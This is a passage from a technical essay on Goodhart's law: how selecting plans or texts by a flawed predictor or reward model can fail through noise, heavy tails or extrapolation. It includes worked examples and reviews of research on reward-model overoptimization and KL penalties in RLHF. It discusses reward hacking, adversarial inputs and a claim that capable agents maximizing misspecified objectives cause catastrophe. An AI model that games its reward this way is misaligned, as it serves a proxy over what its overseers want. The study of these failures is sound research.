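| Any distribution with a finite mean and no upper limit | Lighter than every exponential | Grows without limit |
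| Normal | Exponential | Levels off above the average |
| Light-tailed | Subexponential | Returns to the average |
| Power law, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the error | Power law | Grows without limit |

If prediction errors are independent of the plans' true values, selection never makes the expected result worse than a random choice. The appendix proves this by fixing the error at some value x. A plan with that error is accepted only if its true value V is at least t − x, where t is the acceptance threshold, and requiring V to exceed a threshold can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall. One commenter therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", since the planner merely ends up where it started. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill completely while it learns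 another. They added that a random choice may be very bad when the system choosing is extremely capable.

### Weak and strong versions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead classify the outcomes by the correlation between rating and true value among the top-rated plans. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative.

By this standard, even normal errors produce a weak effect. In the case with equal standard deviations, the correlation is 0.71 among all plans, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. But the expected true value keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter. The falling correlation only shows that ratings are less useful for ranking the plans that have already passed a strict threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They also redefine the other two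 terms, calling the effect weak if the expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the correlation between predicted and true value negative among the plans with the highest predictions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value rises and then falls back towards the average. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that choosing a smaller fraction of plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation among all plans. At a correlation of 0.9, this would mean keeping the top 48%, which would rule out nearly every search a planner might do.

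The rule seems much too strict, even for the case it was derived from. The paper takes the variance of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 to be 1, but it is 1/12. The averages below are for one of the paper's examples, with a correlation of 0.9 and an error density proportional to x^(−3.5).

| Fraction of plans kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 11% | 0.90 |
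| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

The best stopping point is near the top 11%. Too much selection eventually loses most of the gain, as the paper argues, but the loss starts later.

### Penalizing departures from a trusted model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers fit a reward model to people's ratings of text and then train a language model to write text that gets a high reward. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they typically limit this optimization by subtracting a penalty for departing from the original language model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the new model's probability of producing a text x and Q(x) is the original model's, the divergence is the sum over all texts of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often writes things the original would hardly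 ever write. For example, taking the best of 100 samples from the original model gives a divergence of about 3.6.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail to protect against errors in the reward if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any reward target, however high, and any limit on divergence from the original model, however small, some model exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If true value is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the expected true value of such models is no higher than the original model's in the limit as the divergence approaches zero.

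With Student-t errors, for example, the original model might have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ of producing an error above a million. A new model that produces such an error once in 100,000 texts, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average reward about 15 higher. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.0003, because the two rarely behave differently. If the reward were standard normal, raising its average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

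Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each text's probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U is the sum of the error X and the true value V, this factor is e^(X/β) times e^(V/β). If X and V are independent, the two factors act separately, so weakening the penalty shifts the model towards texts with a higher V. If V is standard normal, its expected value under this policy is 1/β for any error distribution with a tail light enough to keep the average of e^(X/β) finite. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero.

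The unfavourable theorem proves only that bad models exist within the limit, and training might not find them. The authors think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to drive both the reward and the divergence up, which could still raise V. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, because once the reward is large, a model could get more reward by making its rare errors more extreme and letting the quality of everything else decline. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

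*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that choosing the best of n samples is safer than training with a KL penalty. For a class of rewards with tails that may be heavier than exponential but are lighter than any power law, it shows that the chosen sample's reward grows no faster than a power of ln n, so reaching extreme rewards takes many samples. But a bound on the reward doesn't show that the true value improves. If the true value V is standard normal and the error is independent and drawn from the heavy-tailed part of this class, the true value of the best of n still returns to the average as n grows.

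### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tried to find out which case applies in practice by testing two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (the units of text that language models process), and gave Starling another 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses a tail's largest values to estimate how heavy it is and should level off if the tail is heavy.

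The small model's rewards on random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the Llama texts. An outlier made Starling's rewards on random strings ambiguous. The paper gives this result less weight, since no one would start from a model that writes random strings.

Random samples rarely reach far into a tail, so the researchers also searched for high-reward texts directly, using a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best text they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would create a divergence of about 13 while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The unfavourable theorem instead requires enormous rewards with little divergence.

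These results suggest light tails, but the evidence is limited. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and the experiment measured U, not X. The paper notes that U could be light-tailed even if X and V are both heavy-tailed, because they could cancel each other, but it calls this unlikely.

A light-tailed error independent of the true value V would never make heavy optimization harmful. Yet in earlier experiments with reward models, true quality fell when optimization went far enough. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent. Other reward models may also have heavier tails than the two tested.

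### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is the most questionable assumption in these theorems. One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found it implausible that the errors would resemble independent noise, because people worry about Goodhart's law precisely when a measure behaves differently in different situations. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but it wouldn't in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written by a superhuman manipulator.

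The post concedes that independence fails in practice, because more complicated plans probably vary more in true value and are also harder to evaluate. In the discussion below it, the authors defended independence as a simplification. They argued that some features of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, while others, such as an optimistic tone or sophisticated vocabulary, raise it for no good reason, and that the latter needn't have much effect on true value either way. They also said that they assumed independence because they had set out to study regressional Goodhart, and that they think extremal Goodhart is more important overall.

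This is a fair defence of the unfavourable theorem, because it shows that noise can ruin a search even when nothing else is wrong. It is a weaker defence of the favourable theorem, which someone might want to use as a reason to search harder. Kwa and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. V is standard normal, and plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Plans outside that range have no error. Every plan's error is light-tailed and averages zero, and the ratings are more accurate than if every plan had errors with a standard deviation of 2. With that uniform error, a plan rated 20 would be worth 4 on average. In the counterexample it is worth about 0.8, because nearly all plans rated that high are worth between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit under extreme selection as 0, but it is actually 1, because plans near the top of that range need the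 smallest errors to get extreme ratings. With either limit, the expected value stops growing.

The favourable result therefore depends on the best plans having errors too. If a plan's error X is independent of its true value V, excellent plans are overrated as often as mediocre ones, which helps them reach the top of the list. A predictor that is more accurate about excellent plans overrates them less, so they are less likely to reach the top.

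When prediction error depends on a plan's true value, search can also do worse than a random choice. Suppose most plans are worth about 0 and the predictor rates them correctly. One plan in a hundred is a disaster worth −100, and its rating is equally likely to be 200 too high or 200 too low. The error still averages zero for every plan, but a search over 1,000 plans has a 99% chance of including a disaster rated 100, which it will choose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value of the selected plans can go to minus infinity as selection becomes extreme. This happens in a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse plans.

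Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two dependent cases exactly. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, plans rated above a high threshold m have an expected true value of about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that true values vary more than errors, which ensures that a + c is positive and that the expected value keeps growing as the threshold rises. Without that assumption, it can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of rating. This failure would be easy to notice, though, because a + c is the covariance between rating and true value, so higher ratings would go with worse results even among ordinary plans.

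Their second case is harder to detect from the size of the errors. True values are exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly in plans with low true values. As selection increases, the expected true value falls toward zero, the lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x², plans rated above 10 are worth about 0.01 on average. If that chance is 1/x⁴, they are worth about 0.0001. Someone who measured the tail of the error here, as Kwa and colleagues tried to do, would pick the wrong predictor as the safer one to optimize against.

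A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a single mistaken assumption can produce dependence. A program recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The designers use a measure that underestimates this drift to choose the program's step size, which controls how quickly its recommendations change. Across 100,000 random step sizes, the measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. But the step size with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. The measure's error is the same every time someone evaluates that step size, so it isn't random.

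In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi attribute such failures to causal structure rather than to the tails of distributions. They distinguish three structures that connect a goal, a measure and the data a model learns from, including the familiar one in which a hidden factor influences both the goal and the measure. They conclude that a model trained without accounting for this structure can end up optimizing something other than the true goal.

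## Plans outside the predictor's region of competence

Extremal Goodhart starts when a very high rating is a sign that a plan is unlike those the predictor was tested on. The predictor's errors on such plans may be large and nearly all positive, in which case averaging cannot remove them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra words no longer improve them. The paper suggests that this kind of failure, more than noise, explains why true quality in its experiments first rose and then fell.

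### Two ways for the relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In one, model insufficiency, plans and outcomes are related in the same way everywhere, but the predictor has learned a simplified version of the relation that is accurate only near its training data. Their example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the true relation's higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range.

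Suppose the SmartVault can close a door with any motor power p from 0 to 20. The true value is V = 10p − p²/2, because more power closes the door faster but also makes it more likely to jam. The recordings cover powers from 0 to 4, where V runs from 0 to 32. The best straight line through them is U = 8p + 1.33, with an error of at most about 1.3 in that range. But U keeps rising with p, so the search chooses p = 20, where the predicted value is 161 and the true value is 0. The best choice was p = 10, where the true value is 50.

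The other form is a change in regime, where the relation is different in the region that selection reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. In the vault, suppose the predictor's formula for V is exact up to a power of 9, but at any higher power a fuse blows and the door stays open. The search chooses p = 10, where the predicted value is 50 and the actual value is 0.

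This difference affects how the predictor can be fixed. A more flexible model could have learned the first relation from the same data, because the recordings from 0 to 4 already show a slight curve, but no recording made below a power of 9 contains any information about the fuse.

The relation between U and V can change at a single plan. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post that Garrabrant now considers out of date, U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and V is the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. V equals U except at U = 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between them is 0.994. Picking the highest U from ten random plans has a 1% chance of selecting the plan with U = 1,000, and picking it from 5,000 has a 99% chance.

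### A correlation inside a disc

Garrabrant's more realistic example starts with correlated, normally distributed U and V, but only points inside a disc around the origin are feasible. A shared budget could produce a limit of roughly this shape, because a plan that spends everything on raising U has nothing left for V.

If U and V have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a disc of radius 3 excludes fewer than 3% of the points, and the correlation among the rest is still about 0.77. Without the disc, a plan's expected V would be 0.8 times its rating U, however high the rating. With the disc, V can't exceed √(9 − U²). At a rating of 2.9, V is therefore at most 0.77 and averages 0.58, whereas its expected value without the disc would be 2.3. At a rating of 3, V must be 0.

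| Number of plans N | Average U of the top-rated plan | Average V of the top-rated plan | Average V without the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.0 | less than 0.1 | 4.9 |

Both U and V rise as the search grows to about a hundred plans. After that, U keeps rising toward the edge of the disc, while V falls back toward zero, the expected value of a random plan. This resembles the collapse under heavy-tailed errors, but nothing here has a heavy tail. At this point the shape of the feasible region determines which plan is chosen, and the correlation hardly matters.

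### A model with small errors and a worthless choice

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct an example with no noise. A decision-maker chooses a treatment t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum of y at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The historical data contain unlimited examples, spread evenly over all treatments, each with its exact outcome.

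The decision-maker fits a straight line through the origin, U = βt, by least squares. The best slope is the average of t times the outcome, divided by the average of t². The first average is (1 + t₀)y/6 and the second is 1/3, so

β = (1 + t₀)y/2.

The slope is positive, so the line is highest at t = 1. The forecast there is (1 + t₀)y/2 and the true outcome is 0, which makes the whole forecast error. Yet the line can fit the data as closely as anyone likes. If ε = 1 − t₀ is the width of the falling part, the mean squared error is

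ε(4 − ε)y²/12.

As ε shrinks, this goes to zero while the overestimate at t = 1 grows toward y.

With y = 100 and t₀ = 0.99, the fitted line is 99.5t. It explains 96% of the variation in outcomes and is never wrong by more than about 1.5 for any treatment up to 0.99. On average, it underestimates the outcome by a quarter of a point. The decision-maker chooses t = 1, expects 99.5 and gets 0, whereas t = 0.99 would have given 100.

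This is model insufficiency, even though the data cover every possible treatment. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop might be unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one dimension, and they argue that realistic problems with many variables have far more room for small regions of large error.

### Why splitting the data doesn't help

The usual way to get a second estimate with independent errors is to split the data, choose a plan with a model trained on one half, and evaluate that plan with a model trained on the other. This works if the errors come from noise.

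In the noiseless example, fitting either half of the data gives the line 99.5t, so the second model also predicts 99.5 for t = 1 and appears to confirm the first. Splitting makes the second model's noise independent of the choice, but it can't remove an error that every model of that type would make. The actual outcomes of treatments near 1 would have revealed the problem, but they make up only one example in a hundred in the data.

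A more flexible model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bastani and colleagues give a second example, with noise, in which the model can represent the truth exactly. An agency sends refugees to one of two towns, A and B. A person's expected outcome is bx in either town, where b is positive and x is a personal trait that averages zero. The model has one weight on x for everyone and an additional weight on x for people sent to town B. Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data determine the sum of the two weights, which is b, but provide little information about how to divide b between them.

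Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it divides the weight b into two equal parts. The forecasts for town B are then bx, which is correct, but those for town A are bx/2. When x is negative, bx/2 is higher than bx, so the model recommends A and predicts an average gain of about 0.2b across all refugees. The real gain is zero. Another sample of the same size would give nearly the same weights and predicted gain. The paper proves that the predicted gain can stay above about 0.13b while the model's average error shrinks to zero, provided that assignments to A become rarer as the data grow.

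### Refugees and employment

To see how often researchers rely on this kind of evaluation, Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. Of the 55 they found, 53 measured the improvement with a model rather than outcomes alone, and 35 of those used the same model that was used to choose the decision. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy to defend the result, but the straight line was also accurate.

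They then simulated an agency that assigns refugees to 43 locations. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment was half a personal effect plus half a location effect, with no interaction between the two. Since every location had a fixed number of places, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000, and used the same models to predict how much employment would improve. The type of model used in an earlier study of real refugees predicted a gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees ranged from 22% to 75%.

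Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model, some of it for another and none for the third. Inverse probability weighting uses only the refugees who happened to be sent where the new policy would have sent them. Its estimates were correct on average, but with 43 locations there were so few of these refugees that any single estimate was very uncertain.

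The simulation shows that the method can produce large false gains, but it does not show that the published gains were false. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the assignments from their earlier study, for which the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points in employment. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points, and two methods that combine it with the model gave 9.6 and 10.8. They found no evidence that the winner's curse had produced the original result. They suggest that one possible reason is that their models pulled extreme predictions toward the average.

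This is good evidence that the gain was not wholly imaginary, but it could still be a considerable overestimate. The 95% interval for the first of those figures runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points, and only one of the three intervals excludes zero. Bastani and colleagues regard this as typical of medium-sized datasets, which are large enough to make a model look accurate but too small to check it on the unusual decisions an optimizer prefers.

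### Constructed plans and adversarial examples

A planner that samples may need many samples to reach a bad region. In the noiseless example with a peak at 0.99, choosing the top-rated of 10 random treatments gives an average outcome of 87, compared with 50 for a random choice. Choosing the top-rated of 1,000 gives an average of 10. Gradient ascent reaches t = 1 from any starting point, because the line slopes upward everywhere.

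The gap between random sampling and gradient ascent becomes very large when a plan has many parts. Suppose a plan sets twenty actuators, each with the same true curve and the same fitted line, and its value is the average over all twenty. The top-rated of 10,000 random plans is rated about 74 and is worth about 73, because only an occasional actuator lands in the last hundredth of its range. Gradient ascent sets every actuator to 1, which produces a plan rated 99.5 and worth 0. Random sampling would need about 10⁴⁰ plans to produce one with all twenty actuators above 0.99, which is more than any sampling planner could draw.

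The same arithmetic explains adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has optimized until a trained model gives a confident wrong answer. Tian and colleagues optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. If a classifier's score depends equally on d inputs, nudging all of them in the direction that raises the score changes it √d times as much as a typical random change of the same size, or nearly 400 times as much for an image with 150,000 colour values. A commenter on *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* drew this connection and suggested that high-dimensional inputs are one of the conditions for the effect.

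Planning with a learned model is a similar search, over actions instead of colours. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues describe it as an agent's adversarial attack on its own model, and argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to find plans that exploit the model's errors. They trained a model of a chemical reactor on recordings of a conventional controller, then used gradients to plan how three valves should raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The model predicted that this would work, but in the simulated reactor the pressure exceeded its safety limit of 300 kPa.

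The number of actions mattered too. On Cartpole, where the controls are very simple, neither gradient planning nor the cross-entropy method found anything to exploit. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with more joints to control, gradient planning predicted far higher rewards than it got, while the cross-entropy method had a smaller gap. When the robot replanned after every step, gradient planning failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. Replanning made things worse because each search started from the previous solution, so every action was optimized for more rounds.

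Gradient planning is riskier in these examples because it uses the slope of the model's forecast, and training the model to forecast accurately does not ensure that the slope is reliable. Agrawal and colleagues make this point and add that gradient steps can lead smoothly out of the familiar region. Any method that builds on its own highly rated plans can also end up outside it. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of predictor, task and planner, with the cross-entropy method and a related sampling method as the planners. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so a strong search does not always leave the region of competence.

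### Failure without warning

A predictor interpolates when it forecasts a plan that lies among plans with known outcomes, and extrapolates when the plan lies beyond them. Interpolation errors show up in tests because the tests contain plans of the same kind. If these errors are normally distributed, the overestimate of the chosen plan's value also grows slowly as the search widens, so someone who had tracked it could roughly estimate how large it would be in a much wider search.

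Extrapolation shows no such trend. Suppose the vault with the fuse has never used a power above 8. Every plan so far has matched its forecast exactly, which gives the owner a good reason to allow a stronger search. The first plan with a power of 10 then fails completely. The record was accurate for the plans it covered, but it contained no information about this one.

A learned predictor can also have a flaw within its data that ordinary tests miss. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the Wall task to faulty recordings. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures, but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, and its validation error was normal. The planner's failing plans used excessively large actions, whose effect on position the model underestimated by half. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected labels, the share of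 solved problems that the search later lost fell from 52% to 5%.

Tian and colleagues tried several scores for separating plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working, and most were close to chance, which is again 0.5. The predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, which measures how unfamiliar that state is, did slightly worse than chance. Scores based on the actions themselves reached 0.63 on Wall but no more than 0.56 on the cube task.

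The poor result for familiarity makes sense because the search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the goal, and the goal resembles the training data. On the cube task, 95% of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images are. The only error was in predicting which outcome the actions would produce, and a score computed from the predicted outcome can't detect that.

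### Is this only distribution shift?

Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" when a model is used on inputs unlike its training data. A reader of Garrabrant's original post on the four types objected on similar grounds that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data shouldn't count as Goodhart's law. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between training and use counts. But when optimizing a proxy makes it large, and its large value causes the mismatch, the optimization has caused the failure.

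The objection is right that the predictor makes the same mistake in both cases. The fuse would also blow if someone set the vault's motor to 10 by accident. But the cases differ in how the predictor came to evaluate such a plan, which affects whether searching less can help. If the vault's camera gets dirty, the forecasts get worse whether the search compares five plans or five million. The planner can avoid blowing the fuse by searching less, however, and this is the idea behind quantilization, which picks at random from the better plans instead of taking the top one.

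Selection also favors plans whose value the predictor overestimates. If the predictor's errors in an unfamiliar region average zero, the outcomes of plans chosen at random from that region will match their forecasts on average, but a search for the best forecast will mostly pick overrated plans.

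## Which effect dominates, and how to tell them apart

If a chosen plan does much worse than its forecast, the shortfall alone doesn't show why. The planner may have compared many plans with ordinary forecast errors and picked one that looked best because its forecast was too high by chance. Or it may have picked a plan outside the range of cases the predictor was based on. Both can happen in a single search, so it helps to assess them separately.

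Let p be the chance that the chosen plan lies outside the predictor's region of competence. The expected overestimate is then

E[X] = (1 − p) × E[X | inside] + p × E[X | outside].

This is true of any planner, because the chosen plan always lies either inside or outside the boundary. The inside term is regressional, and the outside term is mostly extremal with some selected noise.

### What moves each term

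*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error inside the region. It concerns AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. Let h² be the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true value, s the standard deviation of the ratings, and κ the average of the largest of N standard normal numbers. If everything is normal, the winner's average overestimate is

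(1 − h²) × s × κ,

plus the average of any error that all the candidates share. Noisier ratings raise both 1 − h² and s. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, for example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the inside term nearly four times as large. A wider search increases it only as fast as κ, which is 2.51 for 100 plans and 3.85 for 10,000.

The same paper points out that a rule for accepting plans is also a form of selection. Suppose a change would make the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation e. If the system adopts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the average error of an adopted change is about 1.53e. An owner who considers a single plan and carries it out only if the forecast looks good faces the same bias.

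The outside term depends mainly on p. While p is small, p is roughly the number of outside plans in the search multiplied by the chance that any given one is rated higher than the best ordinary plan. So p grows almost in proportion to N, much faster than κ does. It also depends on how widely the predictions for outside plans vary, since a plan needs an exceptional rating to win.

The direction of the error also matters. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were designed for. If a predictor underrates unfamiliar plans in this way, the search rarely chooses them, so the outside term stays small, though the planner may miss some excellent plans.

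### A worked case

In an invented example, 99.9% of the plans the SmartVault could draw are ordinary. Their true values have a standard normal distribution, and their prediction errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, independent of true value. The other 0.1% depend on something the predictor never learned about. They all have a true value of −10, but their predicted values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

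The predictor would probably pass a test on 200 random plans, because its average error over all plans is 0.01 and the sample would most likely include none of the bad ones.

In a search over 1,000 plans, the ratings of ordinary plans have a variance of 1 + 0.25, so their standard deviation is 1.118. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages 3.24, which puts the best ordinary rating at about 3.62. An outside plan has to be 1.21 of its own standard deviations above average to beat that, and the chance of this is about 11.5% once the variation in the best ordinary rating is included. The search contains one outside plan on average, so the number that beat every ordinary plan averages 0.115. Because a search can contain no outside plans or several, the chance that at least one beats every ordinary plan is 1 − e^(−0.115), or 11%.

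An ordinary plan's expected true value is 0.8 times its rating, because true values account for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in ratings. An ordinary winner therefore has an expected true value of about 2.9, while an outside winner has a true value of −10. The average, weighted by the probability of each kind of winner, is about 1.5.

| Plans compared | Chosen plan is outside | Predicted value | True value | Inside term | Outside term |
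|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 5.2 | −3.7 | 0.41 | 8.4 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 7.5 | −9.9 | 0.01 | 17.4 |

The forecast rises in every row, but the true value is highest at about 200 plans, where it averages 2.1. The two terms are equal at about 300 plans. By 10,000, the outside term is about twenty times larger than the inside term, even though nearly half of the chosen plans are still ordinary. The inside term shrinks in the last two rows only because the planner chooses fewer ordinary plans. The average error on the ordinary plans it does choose grows from 0.56 at 100 plans to 0.87 at 10,000.

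Making the bad plans rarer only delays the failure until the search is larger. If one plan in a million were of this kind instead of one in a thousand, a search over 100,000 plans would choose a bad one about 0.5% of the time, but a search over ten million would choose one about 22% of the time.

The ratings of the bad plans don't have to vary this much. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third is rare, with a probability of 2%, an acceptability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64. Its reward is only 0.02 above that of the best output, and the correlation between reward and acceptability is still 0.88. Choosing the highest-reward output from four samples raises the average acceptability from 0.74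 to 0.84. Choosing from 100 samples lowers it to 0.47, because the rare output is then among the samples 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears.

### The conditions for each effect

| | Regressional error dominates | Extremal error dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Compares few plans | Compares many plans, or builds them by following the ratings |
| Plans it can reach | Come from the same source as the test plans | Include kinds that the tests seldom or never covered |
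| Error | Has nothing to do with the kind of plan | Is large and positive for some kinds of plan |
| True value at the highest ratings | Keeps rising with the rating | Levels off or falls |

No single row is enough to tell which effect dominates. A search over ten million plans can stay inside the region of competence if the tests covered every kind of plan the vault can carry out. Gradient ascent can leave the region even from a single starting point. A search that leaves the region does little damage if the predictor underrates the plans there.

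The last row covers cases like the motor power example, where predicted value kept rising with power after true value had begun to fall. A limit on which plans are feasible, like the disc that ruled out plans with both U and V very high, has the same effect even when the forecasts for ordinary plans have no flaws.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that as optimization increases, the four types of Goodhart's law tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They also warn that weak optimization may give no sign of the extremal problem. The worked case follows this order. A planner that had only compared ten plans at a time would choose an outside plan about three times in a thousand, and its owner would see mostly small, ordinary disappointments.

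*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves something similar for an agent whose stated objective carries limited information about what people want. Unless the objective carries an astronomical number of bits of that information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe and does worse than an uninformed policy. But for any number of bits, some objective does better than the uninformed policy if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This second result guarantees only that such an objective exists, and the designers may not have written one down.

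### Unbiased errors of very different sizes

Some cases are hard to classify. Yudkowsky imagines ten possible actions, each with an unbiased estimate of its value. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100.

The best rating among the five good actions averages about $12.30. Each bad action has a 37% chance of beating that, so 90% of the time at least one of them does. On average, the planner expects about $99 and loses about $17. It would lose only $5 by choosing at random.

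Which label fits this case depends on the tests as well as on the errors. It looks extremal because the errors depend on the kind of action and the search does worse than chance. But half of the ten available actions are badly measured, so a test that covered all ten would find a typical error of about $71, too large for anyone to trust a forecast of $99. If the tests had covered only the five well-measured actions, the other five would lie outside the region of competence, and the extremal label would fit.

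If the planner knows how noisy each estimate is, ordinary shrinkage is a sufficient remedy. With a normal prior that has the same mean and standard deviation as the ten true values, a $99 estimate for a badly measured action shrinks to about −$3, while a $12.30 estimate for a well-measured one shrinks to $12. The planner then chooses a good action almost every time. If it doesn't know which estimates are noisy, the problem is the same as with the vault in the worked case.

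In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a very large error does little harm. True values are standard normal, and every rating is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A planner that compares 100 plans chooses the best of the fifty or so that are overrated. On average, that plan is rated about 12.2 and is worth 2.2. The choice is still nearly as good as possible, since the best of all 100 plans averages only 2.5. Bayes' rule can recover almost all of the remaining 0.3, because a rating near 10 must be too high and one near −10 must be too low.

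The size of a disappointment is therefore poor evidence about its cause. In this last case, harmless noise caused a shortfall of 10, and a plan from outside the region can fall short by much less.

### A rise and fall proves little

True value can rise and then fall with optimization even without extremal Goodhart. Independent heavy-tailed noise has this effect, as in the earlier case with Student-t errors, where every plan's error came from the same distribution. People often take the pattern as a sign of extremal Goodhart, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines an effect as extremal if further optimization past some threshold produces worse outcomes.

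*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fits true quality in its reinforcement learning experiments to the curve d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. It suggests that regressional Goodhart shows up in α and expects extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for β, the term that eventually makes quality fall. However, its proof that noise alone can't cause a fall covers only cases where true values are normal and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, and it acknowledges that other kinds of noise might cause one. The fit is therefore compatible with extremal Goodhart but can't establish it.

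Selecting on a faulty score can lower the true reward from the start, or only after an initial rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the exact result of picking the highest-scoring of n outputs, for n up to 4,096, with two different faulty scores. The first score overrates outputs that are rare and bad. As n grows, the true reward climbs to about 0.68, then sinks towards 0.10 as the worst of these outputs is selected more often. The second score makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. An ordinary test would have included that output many times.

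A fall below the value of a random plan is better evidence, because errors that are independent of true value can't cause it. In the worked case, the true value falls to −9.9, while a random plan is worth about 0. But such a fall only shows that error and true value are related. Yudkowsky's planner also does worse than a random plan, and its tests might have covered every action.

### A second predictor

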